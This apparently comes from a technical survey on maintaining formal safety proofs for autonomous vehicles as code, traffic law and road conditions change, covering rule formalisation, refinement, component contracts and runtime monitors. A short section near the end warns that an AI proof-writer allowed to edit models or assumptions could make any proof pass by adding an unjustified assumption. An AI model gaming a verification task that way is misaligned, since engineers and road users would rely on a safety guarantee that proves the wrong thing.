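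These are single cases rather than averages, but the developers recorded how much effort each change took. The effort depended on whether the change broke an invariant that many other proofs used, and the number of changed lines predicted it poorly. Similarly, in the ground-robot models, letting obstacles move adds only a few symbols to the program but changes both the invariant and the requirement.

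Proofs for a driving system could take less work to maintain than seL4's. They mostly concern designs, which are far shorter than 7,500 lines of code, and a safety controller like the one Selvaraj and colleagues verified lets developers replace the rest of the planner without a new proof. A model checker can also repeat its search without human help, as it did for Bosch and Cariad. Hasuo estimates one person-month per RSS scenario, much less than the larger seL4 changes took, but that is an estimate for new rules, not a record of repairs.

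Stronger reasons suggest that a whole driving system would take more work to prove again. The kernel's developers can choose changes that fit its existing design, and they can leave experimental features unproved until those features are ready. A robotaxi company can postpone dealing with a new type of roadworks only by keeping its cars away from it. Manufacturers document the behaviour of the processors the kernel runs on, but no comparable documentation exists for the cyclists a car meets. Software releases also follow each other quickly. If a change needed a person-year of proof and the next release was due in 77 days, nearly five people would have to work on the proof in parallel, provided they could divide it up.

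Neural networks also make proofs harder to reuse. When programmers edit ordinary code, most of it stays the same, and many of the lemmas about it still hold. Retraining a network can change all of its weights, so engineers may have no unchanged part whose proof they can keep. They then have to run an automatic verifier on the whole network again.

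## What must be proved again when the rules change

A driving system can lose its guarantee even if the vehicle, roads and software stay the same. When a legislature amends a traffic rule or the car crosses a border, the old proof remains valid, but its specification no longer matches the law. Engineers then have to translate the new rule into a formula before they can prove anything about it, and the wording of traffic law allows many translations.

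### From a German overtaking rule to three formulas

Under § 5(4) of Germany's road traffic regulations, the StVO, a driver who moves into the left lane to overtake must not endanger anyone following there. The driver must return to the right lane "as soon as possible" and must not obstruct the slower road user. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, wrote these duties in temporal logic:

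1. G (car begins overtaking → safe distance to the vehicles behind)
2. G (car starts to merge back ↔ enough room to return)
3. G (car finishes overtaking → safe distance to the vehicles behind)

The formulas capture only the structure of the rule, so each term in them still has to be defined using positions and speeds. These definitions take up most of the paper. To define "overtaking", the researchers marked four moments: the car touches the lane divider, is fully in the left lane, touches the divider again, and is fully back in its original lane. They also wrote a program that works out which lane a car is in, and used the theorem prover Isabelle to prove it correct.

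Defining "endanger" took legal research. A driver may make the car behind slow down, as long as that car can do so safely. Rizaldi and colleagues therefore required a minimum distance between the overtaking car and the car behind it, like the following distance in RSS. German law gives no fixed figure for this distance, because it depends on the road surface, both cars' speeds and the reaction time.

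Suppose a car pulls out at 30 m/s (108 km/h) in front of another travelling at 40 m/s (144 km/h), and both can brake at 8 m/s². If the driver behind reacts within a second, the gap must be at least 84 metres. The minimum is 64 metres for a reaction time of half a second and 124 metres for two seconds. The statute is compatible with all three distances, so anyone writing a proof must choose one.

The second formula may also be stricter than a court would be. Read literally, the double arrow requires the car to merge back as soon as there is room, so a driver passing two lorries that are far apart would have to return to the right lane between them.

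Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues formalised rules for German motorways in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, drawing on the StVO, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and lawyers' advice. Before writing any logic, they restated each rule precisely in ordinary language so that lawyers could check it. They explain that traffic rules are usually imprecise because courts must be able to decide cases with little evidence.

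Their rule on following distance has an exception for vehicles that cut in:

G (a vehicle is ahead in the same lane ∧ it did not cut in during the last t_c seconds → the car keeps a safe distance)

Without the exception, any driver who cut in would put the automated car in breach. But the formula sets no minimum distance for t_c seconds, so a car that accelerated towards the vehicle in front would still comply. A separate rule has to forbid collisions.

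Other motorway rules leave similar gaps for engineers to fill:

| Rule in ordinary language | What engineers have to decide |
|---|---|
| Do not brake abruptly without reason | How hard is "abruptly", and which reasons count |
| Do not drive so slowly that you impede traffic | Which speed is too slow |
| In a queue, you may pass vehicles on their right at a slightly higher speed | When traffic counts as a queue, and how much faster is "slightly" |
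| Keep an emergency lane open in slow-moving traffic | When traffic counts as slow-moving, and how wide the road must be |

### The same car in another country or state

Mehdipour and colleagues note that traffic rules differ between countries and localities. A different speed limit only changes a number in the specification, but other differences change what the car has to do. In slow traffic on a German motorway, cars in the leftmost lane must keep left and all others must keep right, which opens a lane for emergency vehicles before one arrives. In Virginia, drivers who see and hear an emergency vehicle approaching must move to the nearest edge of the road, clear of any intersection, and stop there until it has passed, unless a police officer directs otherwise.

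Rules about road markings differ too. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 rules that German courts have derived for the solid white line. One forbids crossing the line to turn left into a driveway, a turn that California allows across double yellow lines. *SafeAuto* (2025), which extracts rules from the California Driver Handbook, expresses the handbook's rule on these lines as an instruction to stay to their right "unless" a listed exception applies.

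A company that operates in both places therefore needs two specifications, and each proof assumes that the car correctly identifies which one is in force. The car must also switch promptly from the old requirements to the new ones on the day a revised law takes effect, as Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*.

### A parked lorry and a solid line

Suppose a car has a proved design for a two-lane road with a solid line down the middle. Its specification is

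G ¬(car crosses the line) ∧ F (car at destination)

and the proof assumes that the lane ahead always clears eventually. Then somebody parks a lorry in the lane, leaves too little room to pass and goes away for good. Every possible drive either crosses the line or never reaches the destination, so no controller can satisfy the specification. If the engineers leave the design alone, the car waits forever. Alternatively, they can add an exception, "unless the lane is blocked":

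G (car crosses the line → lane is blocked)

Now they have to define "blocked". If it means the vehicle ahead has stood still for 30 seconds, the car will pull out to pass a queue at a red light. German courts also forbid crossing the line to pass a vehicle that has stopped to turn left and is waiting for oncoming traffic. The definition therefore depends on why the vehicle has stopped, which the perception system has to infer from signs such as hazard lights or an empty cab. The proof needs a new assumption that this inference is correct. Another rule on Zin and colleagues' list allows drivers to cross the line "only in exceptional cases", so a lawyer would also have to confirm that a parked lorry counts as an exceptional case.

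The car must also check for oncoming traffic, which it never had to do while it stayed in its lane. Suppose it needs 40 metres to pull out, pass the lorry and return. Accelerating from a standstill at 2 m/s², it covers that distance in 6.3 seconds. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 88 metres in that time, so the road must be clear for at least 128 metres. If the oncoming car is doing 80 km/h, the distance is about 180 metres. Road authorities often paint solid lines before bends and crests, where the car cannot see that far, so it would stay behind the lorry there even with the exception.

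The old proof does not hold for this manoeuvre, because it relied on the car being safe once it had braked to a stop in its own lane. A car that stops in the oncoming lane may be hit head-on. The new loop invariant must state that the car can either get back behind the lorry or finish passing it before any oncoming vehicle arrives. The proof of progress must also assume that a long enough gap in the oncoming traffic will eventually appear.

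The applicable rule can change during a manoeuvre. When a dashed line becomes solid while a driver is overtaking, German courts require the driver to break off if continuing would mean using the other lane. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar case in which a car overtaking a long truck approaches a traffic sign. A planner that looks only a short distance ahead obeys the rule until the car has too little room to finish overtaking or drop back safely. By then a violation is unavoidable, so the specification has to restrict when the car may start overtaking.

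### Tightening and loosening a rule

The exception for a blocked lane loosens the rule. A car that never crosses the line also never crosses it when its lane is clear, so every drive that satisfied the old rule satisfies the new one. The old safety proof therefore covers the new rule, but the old controller still waits behind the lorry. Engineers need a new controller and a new proof only if they want the car to use the exception.

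Tightening a rule is harder, because the old proof does not show that the car meets the stricter requirement, and perhaps no controller can. Suppose a car 1.9 metres wide must keep one metre from parked vehicles, and there are 3.2 metres between a parked van and a solid line. The car needs 2.9 metres, so it can pass. If legislators raise the clearance to 1.5 metres, it needs 3.4 metres and can no longer pass without crossing the line.

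Many environment assumptions also come from traffic law, and loosening one of those rules can invalidate a proof. In the earlier junction example, an automated car needs 3.5 seconds to cross. Another car is 50 metres away, travelling at 36 km/h and able to accelerate at 3 m/s². If it stops accelerating at the limit of 50 km/h, it takes at least 3.8 seconds to arrive, so the crossing passes the safety check. If the authorities raise the limit to 60 km/h, the other car may accelerate for longer and can arrive after 3.4 seconds, so the crossing no longer passes. The proof that the automated car obeys the speed limit still holds. Engineers therefore have to check where their proofs use an amended rule, both as a duty of their own car and as an assumption about other road users.

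### Ranking the rules

Writing an exception for every possible conflict between rules would be an enormous task. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars, rank the rules instead. Each rule in a rulebook is a function r that gives every possible outcome x a number r(x) ≥ 0, which measures how badly x violates the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. For a speed limit, the number could be the time the car spends above the limit, and for a collision with a person, the energy transferred to that person's body. A car that has to break a rule can then break it as little as possible.

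An outcome x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less. Censi and colleagues apply this to a car that meets an obstacle in its lane and has four possible plans:

| Plan | Stays blocked? | Leaves its lane? | Comes too close to the obstacle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: stop | Yes | No | Yes |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes |
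| c: leave the lane to pass | No | Yes | No |
| d: as c, by a longer path | No | Yes | No |

Getting past the obstacle ranks highest and taking a short path ranks lowest, so plan a is the worst and plan c is better than plan d. If the engineers haven't ranked staying in lane against keeping clear of the obstacle, the planner may choose either b or c. Once they do, it must choose b if staying in lane ranks higher, or c if keeping clear ranks higher.

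A developer can put the rules that apply everywhere in one rulebook and extend it for each region. Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change preserve every strict preference the rulebook already contained: ranking two rules that had no order, merging two rules of equal rank, and adding a rule below all the others. But a new traffic law will rarely belong at the bottom, below rules such as a preference for short paths. If engineers insert it higher up, it can reverse earlier choices, so they have to check those choices again.

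The right ranking may also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026) points out that an ambulance on duty may put progress ahead of the rules on road layout and drive against traffic. Mehdipour and colleagues found no consensus on how far vehicles should follow ranked rules. Censi and colleagues say that, ideally, national regulators would set the priorities after a public debate.

### What a ranked planner guarantees

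*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that breaks the least important rules first. It has 12 ranked rules. The car's own speed and steering limits rank highest, followed by avoiding collisions and making way for ambulances, and keeping to the schedule ranks lowest.

The standard method finds the smallest possible violation of the most important rule, fixes that value and moves on to the next rule. In the researchers' implementation, it found no plan in 51.3% of 1,750 test scenarios and took an average of 4.9 seconds in the rest. Their own method rounds each violation to one of a limited number of levels and combines the levels like the digits of a single number, with the most important rule first. A plan with levels 0 for collision, 3 for lane keeping and 9 for comfort scores 039 and beats one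 that scores 040. This method took 0.38 seconds on average. However, it treats two violations on the same level as equal, so the car may stray further across a line than it needs to if that improves its score on a less important rule.

Even a perfect ranked planner guarantees only that no available plan is better under the ranking. If every plan leads to a collision, it chooses one of them. Halder and colleagues' planner plans only three seconds ahead, assumes that other road users keep a constant velocity and evaluates only a sample of possible plans. It therefore offers no guarantee if another driver brakes suddenly, a case that the reachable sets in online verification cover.

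Using weights is faster but gives up the strict ranking. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner from the truck developer Torc Robotics that adds up squared violations, weighting safety rules much more heavily than comfort. The planner makes a new plan ten times a second, with a median computing time of 28 milliseconds. But a large enough gain in comfort can outweigh a small safety violation. Suppose the weights are 1,000 for leaving the road and 1 for harsh braking. Going five centimetres over the edge adds 1,000 × 0.05² = 2.5 to the total, while braking 2 m/s² harder than is comfortable adds 1 × 2² = 4, so the planner goes over the edge. Collision avoidance is also just a weighted term, and the researchers state that their controller is not formally safe.

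Engineers can keep a stronger guarantee by leaving collision avoidance out of the ranking of rules. A separate check, such as online verification, would reject every plan that could lead to a collision under the check's assumptions, and the planner would use the ranking only to choose among the remaining plans. The guarantee against collisions would still depend on those assumptions, but it would hold however engineers reordered the other rules.

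### Translating traffic law with language models

Experts have formalised only a small part of traffic law by hand. Earlier researchers identified 114 sections of Virginia's driving code that apply to automated vehicles and wrote formulas for six of them. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) used large language models to translate the other 108, which average 273 words each.

In their system, several models each write a formula for the same section. Software compares the formulas and finds sequences of events that one formula allows and another forbids. Language models then judge these cases against the legal text, and the system revises the formulas until they agree. The first drafts had the same meaning for only 25% of the sections, compared with 87% for an older test set of short robot instructions. A similar comparison could show whether an amended rule is looser or tighter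 than the old one, and a lawyer could judge the sequences of events without reading the formulas.

Of the 106 formulas the researchers reviewed, 89 (84%) passed their check. For each formula, people looked at one sequence of events that the formula forbids and decided whether the law forbids it too. This can expose a formula that is too strict, but not one that permits illegal driving. The formula for Virginia's emergency-vehicle rule permits illegal driving, although Saha and colleagues present it as a good example. It represents "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit" by F, which only means "eventually", so a car that ignores an ambulance and pulls over at its destination ten minutes later satisfies the formula.

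Missing vocabulary caused most of the other problems. The models could use 352 basic terms, which often lacked the distances and speeds that the law specifies. A section that describes several kinds of aggressive driving became G ¬(aggressive driving), which a verifier cannot check until someone defines the term.

Zin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate their 20 German rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. The model got 15 rules right when the prompt made it identify who must do what and describe the traffic scene before writing code. It got 12 right when it only had examples, and 11 when the rules were in simplified English. With so few rules, these differences could be due to chance. One translation confused "and" with "or" in a rule about lanes for traffic going straight ahead or turning left. None of the three methods captured the rule that a driver must not start to overtake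 if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. The model also failed to state consistently which rule takes priority when two conflict, and it tended to turn instructions such as "Stop until the light turns green" into bans with no end.

Jian and colleagues' system finds the provisions of Chinese law that apply to a traffic scene and writes out what the car must and must not do. Its answers scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.36 and 0.39 for the best alternatives. But the score measures how many words match an answer written by people, so giving a speed limit of 40 instead of 60 would count as only one wrong word. The researchers also used the system to monitor 20 automated vehicles in a competition with scenarios designed to provoke violations. They found that 85% of the vehicles made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings,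 such as crossing double yellow lines or changing lanes across solid white ones.

Newer models will probably make fewer of the logical errors, since GPT-4.1 is well behind the current ones and Jian and colleagues used a small model with eight billion parameters. GPT-4.1 also often translated vague legal terms into conditions such as "safe distance" without giving a number. This is faithful to the law, but a controller can't evaluate such a condition. A better model could suggest a figure from court decisions or traffic data, but somebody with the authority to do so would still have to adopt it.

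## Methods that carry a proof through a change

When engineers change one part of a driving system, the rest of its model stays the same, and much of the old proof's reasoning still applies. Several methods reuse that reasoning, so engineers have to prove only what the change affects. These methods work best for changes that engineers choose, such as a new braking option, and less well for changes in the driving environment.

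### Refinement: showing that nothing new can happen

Suppose engineers have proved that no drive with a certain controller can end in a collision, and they then remove one of the controller's options. The new controller can do only some of what the old one could, so no drive with it can end in a collision either.

Computer scientists call this relation refinement. A changed program α refines the original program γ, written α ≤ γ, if every state that α can reach is one that γ could also have reached from the same start. The safety proof then carries over by a single rule:

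α ≤ γ → ([γ]P → [α]P)

As in the braking proof, [γ]P means that P is true after every run of γ.

Programmers often refactor a program, rearranging it without changing what it does, and then rerun their old tests to check that nothing broke. In 2014, Mitsch and colleagues applied refactoring to models of vehicles, using proofs instead of tests. They compare only the states that the two programs reach, not the steps that lead there, so engineers can reorganise a controller as long as it reaches no new states. They also ignore variables that the requirement doesn't mention. For a controller that runs in a loop, engineers can use the old system's invariant and compare a single cycle of the new controller with one of the old, rather than whole drives.

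Proofs of progress transfer in the opposite direction from proofs of safety. A controller that only brakes refines the controller in the braking example, because braking was always one of its options. It inherits the safety proof, but a parked car that runs it will never reach its destination. To keep a proof that some run reaches the destination, engineers have to show that the new system can still do everything the old one could, written γ ≤ α.

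| Change to the controller | Old safety proof | Old proof that the car can arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an option | Transfers | Does not transfer |
| Add an option | Does not transfer | Transfers |
| Move duplicated code into one place | Transfers | Transfers |

The last column covers a weak form of progress, which requires only that some run reaches the destination. The theorem therefore still holds if engineers add the option of waiting forever, even though a car that always chooses to wait never moves.

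Many changes on the road add behaviour that the original model excluded, so they are not refinements. If rain halves the braking rate, a car that brakes from 20 m/s travels twice as far before it stops, so it reaches positions that the dry-road model excluded. A cyclist who can ride towards the car also adds behaviour to a model with stationary obstacles. Refinement covers a change only if the original model already allowed for it. For example, a road with constant poor grip refines the ground-robot model with varying grip, as long as the grip is no lower than that model's minimum.

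Refinement can also hide a modelling error. A program that gets stuck reaches no states, so by definition it refines every other program. If an edit accidentally stops the model after one cycle, the refinement proof still succeeds, as would an ordinary safety proof. Engineers can catch this by also trying to prove that the original refines the edited model, which fails because the stuck model can't do what the original did.

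### Adding a gentler way to brake

Many useful changes add behaviour. In an example from Mitsch and colleagues, a car can accelerate if that is safe, stay put if it has stopped, or brake as hard as possible. Engineers want to add braking at half that rate for comfort. The modified car can reach combinations of position and speed that the old car never reached, so refinement fails.

But the old options are still in the model, and the old proof shows that each preserves the loop invariant. The researchers therefore add this fact to the invariant as an assumption. The branches for the old options follow immediately, and only the branch for gentle braking needs a new proof.

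That proof is short. The new option is available only if the gap is at least v²/b, which is the distance the car needs to stop at half the braking rate. After t seconds of gentle braking, the car's speed is v − bt/2 and the remaining gap is at least

v²/b − vt + bt²/4 = (v − bt/2)²/b

This is twice the distance that the car would now need to stop at the full rate, so the old invariant still holds.

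The test is more cautious than necessary. At 20 m/s, with full braking of 6 m/s², it allows gentle braking only if the gap is at least 66.7 metres. A car that decides every 0.1 seconds could brake gently for one cycle, then brake fully, and stop in only 34.3 metres. Loosening the test to that distance would again allow new behaviour, so engineers would need another small proof of the same kind.

### Global, local and ghost refinement

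In 2014, the safety of the final model depended on software applying every refactoring correctly, and Mitsch and colleagues were still writing that software. In *Differential Refinement Logic*, Loos and Platzer made refinement part of the logic, so α ≤ γ became a formula that a prover can prove and no separate layer was needed. In work presented in July 2026, Prebet and Platzer used this logic to turn each refactoring into a theorem. They implemented the method in KeYmaera X, whose small core program checks every step.

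Their refactorings fall into three groups, which differ in how much the engineer has to prove:

| Kind of refinement | When it holds | Example | What the engineer proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | In every situation | Deleting an option | Nothing, because the prover applies a known rule |
| Local | Only under conditions that are true at that point in the program | Replacing a test by a stricter one | That the conditions are true there |
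| Ghost | If the new variable's final value is ignored | Adding a clock | That nothing else in the system uses the variable |

Proving a local refinement requires knowing what has happened before the program reaches the changed part. In Prebet and Platzer's method, software derives this from the program's structure. For instance, if the change comes after the controller's first two steps, the engineer has to prove the condition only for the states those steps can end in.

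New variables need special treatment because refinement compares the final values of all variables, and the original program never sets the clock. The software handles this by assigning the clock an arbitrary value at the end of both programs before comparing them.

Prebet and Platzer tested local refinement on ACAS X, a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to prevent midair collisions by advising pilots to climb or descend. Researchers had already proved a model of the system safe using a condition that refers to all future positions of both aircraft. This makes the condition easy to reason about but too slow to evaluate on board. The same researchers had also written a faster version of the condition that divides the situations into cases, and had proved the two versions equivalent under the system's starting conditions.

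The older rules for replacing one formula with another required the two to be equivalent in every state, not only under the starting conditions. The researchers therefore had to transfer the safety proof by hand, using more than 200 proof commands. With local refinement, the proof takes 16 commands. However, this saving applies to replacing one formula with an equivalent one, which is an easy kind of change, and it relies on a proof of equivalence from the earlier work.

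### From an ideal controller to a real one

The other case study starts from a braking controller that no one could build. It takes control at the exact moment the car reaches the last point from which it can still stop. Such a controller is easy to prove safe because it is never late. A real controller checks only every T seconds, and the case study derives it from the ideal one in four steps:

1. Remove the part of the model that describes motion beyond the last safe point. This is a global refinement.
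2. Add a clock, which is a ghost refinement.
3. Replace the test for accelerating with a stricter one that allows for the delay. This is a local refinement, and it requires a proof that the new limit lies before the old one. It does whenever the acceleration, the braking rate and T are positive.
4. Replace "the controller takes over at the last safe point" with "the controller takes over within T seconds". This is also a local refinement, and it requires a proof that the car can't pass the last safe point during one cycle.

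After step 1, the model is unrealistic because the car in it physically cannot move past the last safe point. Step 4 lifts that restriction by proving that the new controller never needs it. Without that proof, the theorem would apply only to the unrealistic model.

The stricter test in step 3 is algebraically the same as the one in the braking proof. Step 4 requires essentially the same reasoning as that proof's accelerating case. Refinement therefore left the difficult part in place but separated it from the rest, which the software handled. Adding the clock took more than half of the prover's internal steps, but Prebet and Platzer report that it needed only 5 to 10 manual ones, about as many as each of the other steps.

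Their method cannot directly prove the safety of a change that adds behaviour to a safe system, such as the gentler braking. They suggest isolating the new behaviour and then proving only that part safe, but leave this to later work.

### Contracts between components

Refinement compares two versions of a whole system. Engineers can also divide the system into components and give each one a contract that states what the component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. When they change a component, they prove that it still satisfies its contract and reuse the other components' proofs.

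*Tactical Contract Composition for Hybrid System Component Verification* (Müller, Mitsch and colleagues, 2018) shows how to build a safety proof for a whole system from proofs of its components in KeYmaera X. Two components fit together if one's guarantee about its output implies the other's assumption about its input. An output that never exceeds 5 can feed an input that accepts values up to 10, but not one that accepts values only up to 2. The paper proves that the whole system is safe if every component keeps its contract and every connection fits. The accompanying software assembles the system proof, and the core of KeYmaera X checks it like any other.

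A contract for a moving object has to limit how fast a value can change. For example, an obstacle's contract may require that, between two measurements, the obstacle moves no further than its top speed S multiplied by the elapsed time. A robot avoiding the obstacle can rely on this limit without knowing how the obstacle's path is chosen.

A change in one place can still break a contract elsewhere. Suppose an obstacle moves at up to 5 m/s and the robot measures the obstacle's position every 0.1 seconds. With a perfect sensor, the measured position changes by at most 0.5 metres between measurements. If engineers fit a cheaper sensor that may be wrong by up to a metre, one measurement may be a metre too low and the next a metre too high, so the measured position can jump by 2.5 metres. The obstacle's guaranteed speed limit then no longer implies the robot's assumption that the measured position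 changes by at most 0.5 metres. Müller and colleagues had to loosen the assumption and change the robot's controller so that the robot still met its contract.

They compared proofs by component with proofs of the whole system for four models:

| Model | Whole system | By component | Manual steps, whole system | Manual steps, by component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled robot | 32 minutes | 3 minutes | 0 | 0 |
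| Train control | 4¼ hours | 15 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| Robot avoiding a moving obstacle | 15 minutes | 12 minutes | 96 | 31 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 9 minutes | 13 minutes | 131 | 50 |

These times are for a first proof, not for repairing one after a change, but the researchers timed each component separately, so the repair time can be estimated. In the train model, a trackside controller sends speed limits to the train. Proving that controller took 127 seconds, and checking the connections and assembling the full proof took 179 seconds. If only the trackside controller changed, engineers could therefore re-prove the whole system in about 5 minutes instead of more than four hours.

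For adaptive cruise control, the same estimate gives 402 or 618 seconds, depending on which of the two cars' models changed, compared with 568 for the whole system. Contracts don't always save time here because the model is already small, contracts add variables of their own, such as the time of the last measurement, and the whole-system proof used tricks to reduce its variables. Contracts still more than halved the number of manual steps, which take far more effort than a few minutes of computing. However, one person wrote all the proof scripts, and the researchers leave open whether people find it easier to design a system in components from the start.

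A contract would also have helped with Waymo's school-bus fault, even without a proof. It could have required the prediction component never to report that a car waiting at a school bus is in the Waymo vehicle's way. Nobody could prove that about a learned component today, but the contract would have given the developers an exact requirement to test before the release.

### One driving policy for each type of road situation

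Contracts can also divide the road among vehicles. In Bozga and Sifakis's 2022 design, a central coordinator assigned each vehicle its stretch of road. Their 2024 design, described in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, has no coordinator. It sorts every situation a vehicle can meet into three types: following a road, merging and crossing. Overtaking counts as two merges, one into the other lane and one back.

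Merging and crossing have two phases. At first, the vehicle drives so that it can always stop at the sign or traffic light. Once a clearance condition is true, it goes ahead and follows the next vehicle beyond the junction. At a yield sign, the condition is

Vτ + B(V) ≤ d

Here d is the distance from the junction to the nearest vehicle on the main road, V is the speed limit there, τ is the time the autonomous vehicle needs to clear the junction, and B(V) is the distance needed to stop from speed V. The vehicle on the main road must therefore have room to stop even if it drives at the limit the whole time.

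If the crossing takes 3.5 seconds, the speed limit is 50 km/h and braking is 3.4 m/s², the other vehicle must be at least 77 metres away. In the earlier example of online verification, a car could cross in front of a vehicle only 50 metres away, because the software used that vehicle's actual speed. The simpler condition makes the car wait longer, but it is much easier to prove.

The first part of the proof shows that each policy keeps the vehicle within a stretch of free road that no other vehicle may use. The second part shows that this remains true when the vehicle switches policies. Together they cover any number of vehicles on any map that meets the assumptions. A service that expands to a city with the same types of junction needs no new proof. If legislators changed the rule for four-way stops, engineers would have to revise one policy, its clearance condition and the steps of the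 proof that use them.

Some local differences change only a number in the theorem. At traffic lights, the vehicle must be able to enter the junction before yellow turns to red and leave it before any crossing traffic gets a green light. With 3 seconds of yellow and 1 second when all lights are red, it has 4 seconds from the start of yellow to clear the junction. In a city without the all-red second, it has 3 seconds, and the same theorem applies as long as somebody enters the right value.

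Bozga and Sifakis describe their additional assumptions as mild, but several of them often fail in a city:

- Stretches of road separate the junctions, so that a vehicle never has two of them in view on its route, and the roads from which other traffic arrives have no further junctions within view. In the example above, the car needs to see 77 metres of the main road, and many city blocks are shorter than that.
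- The furthest point that a vehicle can see never moves backwards. A van that parks at the corner violates this.
- Speed limits never rise on the way to a junction.

The proof also assumes that perception is correct and that every vehicle follows the same policies, which no service can ensure among human drivers.

Limited visibility makes the car cautious rather than unsafe. If it can see only 60 metres of the main road, it has to assume a vehicle is approaching at the speed limit just beyond that point. The clearance condition is then never met, and the car waits at the yield sign indefinitely.

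### Repairing a computed controller

A synthesized controller has no hand-written proof to preserve, because engineers can rerun the synthesis algorithm after every change. The question is whether they must recompute the whole controller when only one road has closed.

Often they don't. A synthesis algorithm works backwards from the goal, so it can record for each region how many moves the car has left. Leaving out other traffic, a small map might give this table:

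| Region | Next region | Moves left |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | 3 |
| C | D | 2 |
| D | B | 1 |
| E | B | 1 |
| B | Stay | 0 |

The car reaches B because every move takes it to a region with fewer moves left. A program can check this one row at a time. If roadworks close the road from C to D, but there is also a road from C to E, the program can replace D with E in the second row. The car still has two moves left at C, so the row for A remains correct and nothing else has to change.

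If C has no other way forward, the car would have to turn round there or avoid C altogether. The row for A then changes too, followed by every row that relied on A. In the worst case, the program recomputes the whole table.

The effect of adding a road depends on who can use it. If only the automated car gains an option, the old table is still correct, though it may no longer give the shortest route. If other vehicles can now enter region D from a new side road, a move that was safe may no longer be, and the program has to check every row that leads there. The same asymmetry appears in refinement, where added behaviour can invalidate a safety proof.

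Local repair saves little time for small controllers. The state machines for the Urban Challenge rules took at most 6.5 seconds to compute on an old laptop, so a local repair could not save more than that. Repair matters more when the map is large, or when the car discovers the closure while driving and needs a new move before it reaches the cones.

### Suggesting the missing assumption

Sometimes no repair exists, because the changed task is impossible. Software by DeCastro and colleagues handles this for one kind of change, when engineers give the same task to a different robot. Engineers write the task without reference to how the robot moves, and the software adds a description of a particular robot that lists the positions where each command could take it. To change the robot, engineers replace that description and keep the task.

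The description has to account for the robot's movement between two control decisions. The software therefore enlarges every region the robot must avoid, and shrinks every region it must reach, by at least the distance the robot could cover in that time. A faster robot needs larger margins, so it may be unable to do a task that a slower one can do in the same building.

If the task becomes impossible, the software suggests additions to the specification. These can limit what the surroundings may do, require them to do something again and again, or restrict the robot itself. In one example, a factory robot must collect parts from a stockroom and visit two workstations, but stay out of occupied workstations. The specification assumes that each workstation becomes free again and again, and that nobody occupies a workstation while the robot is in it. A robot with inertia might need further assumptions,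 because it cannot turn back at the last moment.

DeCastro and colleagues warn that additions computed without the user's input may no longer express what the user wanted. Their software therefore summarises each suggested addition in a simple statement for the user to judge.

On a public road, the most useful suggestions are those that restrict the vehicle. A company that moves its driving software from a small car to a heavy van can make the van drive more slowly past crossings, but it cannot stop pedestrians from stepping out.

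### Proofs written by AI

Each of these methods leaves some proof for a person to write, such as the new braking branch, the fourth step towards a real controller or a component's invariant. A language model could write these parts instead, and nobody would have to trust it, because the core of KeYmaera X rejects any step that does not follow from its rules. AI systems already write mathematical proofs that proof checkers accept.

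An AI system could remove much of the labour of proving a system again, since it can try one invariant after another without a break. One change to the seL4 kernel took about a person-year to prove. If an AI system could do that work in a few days, proofs could stay current for software that changes every 77 days.

If proofs took little effort to produce, engineers could also check which environment assumptions a theorem needs. They could remove each assumption in turn and have the AI try to prove the theorem without it. A proof would show that the assumption was unnecessary. If the AI finds none, the assumption may be essential or the AI may have missed a proof, so engineers should search for counterexamples at the same time.

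The main danger is that the AI proves the wrong theorem. A mathematician who asks for a proof of a known conjecture can check that the result proves that exact statement. After a change to a vehicle, however, the model, the assumptions and sometimes the specification can all be revised. An AI system that is allowed to edit them can make any proof succeed, for example by adding an assumption about obstacles like the one that let the faulty braking controller pass.

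Engineers should therefore choose the theorem before the AI starts and let it write only the proof. Refinement is well suited to this because software can generate the statement "the new controller refines the old one" from the two versions, so the AI cannot choose an easier statement. For changes that add behaviour, a person still has to review any new assumption, though automatically checking the two conditions that Selvaraj and colleagues proposed would catch some bad assumptions.

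Engineers have to measure how hard a car brakes on a wet road and how fast children run, and somebody with authority has to decide what counts as a blocked lane, because no proof can establish these things.

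## Runtime monitors and fallback manoeuvres

Refinement and contracts keep a proof up to date while engineers work on the design. They do not show that the software in the car follows that design, or that conditions on the road meet the proof's assumptions. A runtime monitor is a program that checks for this during the drive. If a check fails, the car switches to a fallback manoeuvre. The monitor and the manoeuvre can be small enough to prove correct even when nobody can prove the planner correct.

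### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues described in 1998. It combines a capable controller that nobody has proved with a simple one that somebody has. Each control cycle has three steps:

1. The unproved controller, which may be a neural network, proposes an action.
2. The monitor checks whether the loop invariant would still be true at the end of the cycle if the car carried out that action.
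3. If so, the car carries it out. If not, the proved fallback controller takes over.

The invariant is true at the start, and both approved actions and the fallback keep it true. As with Selvaraj and colleagues' safety controller and the stored fallback plans in online verification, the guarantee doesn't depend on the unproved controller.

The monitor has to reject an action while the fallback can still work, so the car in the braking example needs a gap of 36 metres before it can accelerate, more than the 33.3 metres it needs to stop.

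### Deriving the monitor from the proof

A handwritten check, like those Ishii used for Autoware, could contain a mistake that lets an unsafe action through. ModelPlex, part of KeYmaera X, instead generates checks from the proved model and proves them correct. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* explains that ModelPlex also goes further than Simplex by checking whether the car and its surroundings behave as the model predicts.

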